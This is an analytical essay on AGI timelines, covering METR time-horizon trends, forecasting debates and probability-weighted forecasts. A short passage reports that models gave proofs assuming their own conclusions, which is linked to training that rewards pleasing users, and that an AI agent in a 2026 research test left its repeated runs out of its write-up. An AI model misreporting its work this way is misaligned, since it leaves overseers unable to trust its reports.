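Suppose AGI will arrive when the 50% horizon reaches some unknown length. A full-time employee works about 167 hours a month and 2,000 hours a year. Going from 27 hours to 167 takes log₂(167 ÷ 27), or 2.6 doublings, which is about 9.5 months at the current rate. Reaching 2,000 hours takes 6.2 doublings, or about 22 months.

| Horizon needed | Doublings from 27 hours | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
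|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | Autumn 2028 | Summer 2030 |
| A century of work (200,000 hours) | 12.9 | Autumn 2030 | Spring 2034 |

One forecaster might think AGI must be able to do tasks that take a person a working year, while another thinks it must do tasks that take a century. Their requirements differ by a factor of 100, but their dates for AGI differ by only two years at the current rate of progress, or just under four years at the older doubling time of seven months.

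Errors in METR's measurements matter even less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that moves the dates above by only about four months. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time might be wrong too.

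The threshold might also be lower than a working month. Cotra points out that people can rarely split an hour of debugging, but they nearly always split a year-long software project into parts. If most long projects are a series of shorter ones, AI agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to handle projects of any size, with some agents managing others. The 50% horizon would reach 80 hours in under six months. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

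All these dates assume a constant doubling time, which could change even if AI's underlying ability improves steadily. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, Fithian found a fairly regular relationship between human time and difficulty for AI, but checking whether it continues to 2,000 hours would require tasks of that length.

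Still, all the dates in the table fall between 2027 and 2034. Informed people's forecasts of AGI differ by much more than seven years, so most of their disagreement must be about something other than the length of the tasks.

### Does the trend measure what AGI needs?

METR acknowledges the limits of its tasks, which are self-contained, clearly specified and scorable by a computer. The people METR times are new to the project, so a two-hour task is one a new employee could do in two hours. Someone who knew the code might do it much faster. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people, and agents do worse when the work is messier. METR expects time horizons for different kinds of valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

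That variation would be only a modest problem if every horizon grew at the same speed. An ability with a horizon a thousand times shorter than software's would reach software's current horizon in ten doublings, or three years. METR has found similar exponential trends in several other fields, which gives some support to the assumption of equal growth.

But some abilities may not be growing exponentially, or at all. If a system can't learn from one month's work how to do the next month's better, its horizon for that kind of learning is zero, and no amount of doubling would raise it. That would take a new method, and forecasters can't predict from the software trend when somebody will find one.

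Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, proposed the t-AGI scale partly so that forecasters could treat AGI as a matter of degree. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* defines a one-hour AGI as one that beats most experts at most things they can do in an hour, including diagnosing patients and giving legal opinions. A one-day AGI must also negotiate business deals, and a one-month AGI must found companies and become proficient in new fields. A one-year AGI would beat people at basically everything, because people can nearly always divide longer projects into shorter parts. A model with a 27-hour horizon on software might not even be a one-hour AGI, since it could still do worse than experts at other one-hour tasks.

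The scale is most useful for forecasting if AI becomes able to do tasks of the same length at about the same time. One commenter doubted that it would, comparing two jobs that might each take a person a month. Summarising a 10,000-page book looked nearly possible for language models in 2023, but the commenter thought they would never be able to design a new kind of laser sensor, which requires inventing the concepts needed to think about it. Ngo accepted that AI wouldn't become able to do all tasks of one length at the same time, but expected the gaps to be smaller than people who didn't use the scale would think.

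Events since then support the commenter's view of the spread, but not of what would be hard. Ngo named three things graduates could do and AI couldn't: finish a long video game, summarise a whole book and spend a month planning an event. AI can now do the first two. In August 2026 it was still far from able to organise a wedding, and three months later it proved a conjecture that mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859.

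Data from inside AI companies gives another reason for doubt. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated METR horizons with models' performance on real work at OpenAI and Google, using figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) and a Google report. For the same models at 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models of September 2026, Naam extrapolates a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times the estimate of about 12 minutes for work at OpenAI.

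Part of this gap comes from Naam's estimate of 26.7 hours, which is extrapolated from general capability scores. It looks too high, since METR measured at most 27 hours at the easier 50% standard. Differences in experience may explain another part, because a job that takes an experienced OpenAI researcher 12 minutes could take a newcomer an afternoon. Employees may also give models some tasks that nobody could do, an objection that Naam discusses.

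Whether the real horizon is growing as fast as METR's matters more than the 133-fold gap. Going from 12 minutes to a working month takes about 9.7 doublings, which is less than three years at METR's rate but nearly ten if the horizon for real work doubles once a year. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted, though four months is a short period and the pattern may not last.

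Progress on work that requires judgement is even harder to fit to a trend. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR did see progress in designing tests, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models, but a forecaster can't calculate a doubling time from two verbal grades. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and warned that it might not have sped up in other areas.

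### From familiar tasks to new ones

Forecasters who expect AI to gain the missing abilities soon need some reason to think its success will extend to tasks it can't yet do. Abram Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen debated this in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025). Benson-Tilsen thinks many people who expect AGI soon rely on an induction they rarely spell out. They reason that AI can do more tasks every year, so current research will soon fix its weakness at truly novel ones too.

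Benson-Tilsen asks what justifies the last step, and compares it to predicting that horses will soon pull a skyscraper because carriages have gone from one horse to two, then four, then eight. Vehicles did become far more powerful, but only because people invented several other technologies.

Demski answers that AI companies have changed their methods when the old ones neared their limits. Early language models imitated text, so they could at best do what people had written down. In 2022, OpenAI added training on people's ratings of answers, and people can often recognise a better answer than they could write. In 2024, it began rewarding reasoning that led to an answer a computer could confirm, which can take a model beyond what any person can do.

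Demski also doubts that the models' weaknesses are fundamental. For example, the models need far more text than a child hears, but researchers in the BabyLM Challenge, a contest, trained small models to about GPT-2's level on roughly the amount of language a human gets. Benson-Tilsen replied that GPT-2 is much worse than current models. Demski thought the gap was unsurprising given the contest's small budgets.

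Mateusz, who attended a live version of the debate, compared Demski's approach to whack-a-mole. For every weakness Benson-Tilsen named, Demski could suggest a fix. But after enough of these exchanges, Demski should expect weaknesses that nobody had named yet. A confident forecast of superintelligence would need a theory of intelligence that covered those too.

Demski replied that the comparison works for AI safety, where the first mistake with a superintelligent system could kill everyone, but not for making AI more capable. Researchers who fail to make AI more capable can try again as often as they like. They also don't need to remove every weakness themselves if AI gets good enough at AI research to do it for them.

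Unlimited retries are a good reason to expect researchers to succeed eventually, but a forecaster can't use them to predict when. If each remaining obstacle takes six months and researchers work on one at a time, AGI is two and a half years away with five obstacles and 20 years away with 40. Researchers also have to recognize that an attempt failed before they can retry, which is quick for a wrong proof but slow for a bad five-year plan. Mateusz's argument is therefore a reason to doubt a confident date for AGI, but not to doubt that it is coming.

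Demski found that models explained textbook category theory well but made basic mistakes on questions slightly outside it. When asked for new proofs, they often assumed what they were supposed to prove. Demski blamed this partly on training that rewards models for giving people what they ask for. Models have since proved major theorems in Lean, which rejects a proof that assumes its own conclusion. But the problem hasn't gone away. In Epoch AI's 2026 test of AI research, one agent left its repeated runs out of its write-up.

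Benson-Tilsen's list of things that language models probably wouldn't do in the next few years has held up only in part. The new construction in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is a step towards inventing many interesting mathematical concepts, but it is only one construction, and it takes time to see which ideas mathematicians adopt. Claude's work on the exponential time hypothesis seems to count as insightful science that a model did on its own, though reviewers rejected both papers that agents wrote on machine learning. None of these results shows whether a model could match current ones with 300 times less training data.

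So Demski's induction worked in mathematics, and much sooner than Benson-Tilsen seemed to expect. What this means outside mathematics is less clear. Benson-Tilsen had also said that any one performance by current AI could do at most two of three things: be interesting, be superhuman, and show an understanding that carries over to other fields. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is interesting and superhuman, but the two still disagree about whether the understanding behind it carries over.

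### Forecasts that don't name tasks

Some forecasters try to avoid the problem by predicting from the resources that go into AI or from its effects on the economy.

In 2020, Cotra forecast when AI would have an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution by estimating how much computation it would take to train a system roughly as powerful as a human brain, and when somebody could afford it. Estimates based on biology differed enormously. A brain that does 10¹⁵ calculations a second does about 10²⁴ in its first 30 years, whereas evolution might have taken the equivalent of 10⁴¹ calculations to produce such a brain. After weighing these and several estimates in between, Cotra arrived at a median of about 2050.

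The estimates in between depended on how long a system must work before it gets feedback on how well it did. Learning from attempts that last months takes far more computation than learning from attempts that last a minute. To choose a length, Cotra had to guess which tasks a system must practise to become capable enough, so these estimates relied on a guess about which tasks are sufficient.

In a comment on Ngo's post, Kokotajlo said that Cotra and others had in mind something like 10³⁶ calculations for training. He expected about 10²⁹, because he thought training on short tasks and a little on long ones would be enough. If the largest affordable training run grew fourfold every year, it would reach the higher figure nearly 12 years after the lower one.

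Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the future of AI, argued in a 2023 interview that spending on AI could not keep growing so fast for long, because companies would eventually run short of money, chips and electricity. AI is therefore passing possible thresholds for AGI unusually quickly now. Demski gives a similar reason for expecting the yearly chance of superintelligence to drop sharply after 2030 if it hasn't arrived by then.

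Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI needs between one and ten more tenfold increases in computing power, and gives each of the ten possibilities a 10% chance. If computing power grows tenfold every year for four years and then tenfold every five years, the chance of AGI is 40% in the first four years and only 20% in the next ten. But this forecaster assumes that enough computing power is sufficient for AGI. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI also needs an idea that more computing wouldn't produce should halve those figures, then add something for the chance that somebody finds the idea.

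An economic forecast might predict the year when world output first grows by 30%. That endpoint doesn't specify any abilities, but a forecaster needs to know which ones would suffice to choose a date. If AI can design a house, get the permits and order the materials, but can't build it, the number of houses still depends on the number of builders. The forecaster has to decide whether 30% growth would require robots or automating office work would be enough. An economic boom could also happen without AGI, and an AGI could exist for years before businesses made much use of it.

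### Averaging over the possible endpoints

A forecaster who doesn't know which abilities suffice can make a separate forecast for each plausible answer, then average the forecasts, weighting each by how likely its answer is. The illustrative figures below show how this changes the shape of a timeline.

| What AGI needs | Weight | AGI by end of 2028 | By end of 2032 | By end of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
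| Longer tasks of the kind AI already does | 30% | 60% | 95% | 99% |
| Judgement and learning on the job, which improve more slowly | 40% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| New ideas that no current trend measures | 30% | 2% | 10% | 40% |
| **Weighted average** | | **23%** | **52%** | **78%** |

The average forecast gives about a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2032, and so does the forecast of someone certain that AGI needs judgement and learning on the job. But the average gives a 23% chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2028 and a 22% chance that it has not arrived by the end of 2045, while the certain forecaster gives 10% for each. Not knowing which abilities suffice makes very early and very late dates both about twice as likely.

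This makes confident forecasts of either early or late AGI hard to defend. With these figures, a forecaster who gives AGI a 90% chance by the end of 2032 must put at least 89% of the weight on AGI requiring only longer tasks of the kind AI already does. One who gives it less than a 4% chance by the end of 2028 must put less than about 3% of the weight there. Either forecast might be right, but it needs strong evidence about what AGI requires, and a steep graph is not enough to support the first, nor a list of things AI still does badly to support the second.

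Benson-Tilsen thinks ignorance is a reason to expect long timelines. On this view, general intelligence probably needs several ideas and there is no strong evidence that researchers have most of them, so an uninformed forecaster should spread the probability of its arrival over a long period. Demski objects that the same reasoning would once have implied that bridges were many years away.

An uninformed forecaster can also spread probability over time in more than one way. Someone in 2025 who spread it evenly over the next 100 years would have given AGI a 5% chance of arriving within five years. Someone who thought AGI was between 1 and 100 years away, and considered each doubling of the wait equally likely, would have given it a 35% chance. Ignorance alone therefore can't justify Benson-Tilsen's low figure or Demski's 60%.

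The weights should change as evidence comes in. If horizons for messy work inside companies doubled every four months, as those for software do, the first two rows of the table would move closer together and the average would shift towards earlier dates. If they kept falling further behind, the slower endpoints should get more weight.

If 2028 ended without AGI, that would also be evidence about which abilities suffice. The probability that AGI only requires doing longer tasks of the kind AI already does should fall from 30% to 16%, and the probability of AGI by the end of 2045 should fall from 78% to 71%. A forecaster who had been certain that longer tasks were enough would still put the 2045 probability at 98%, because they had ruled out AGI requiring anything else.
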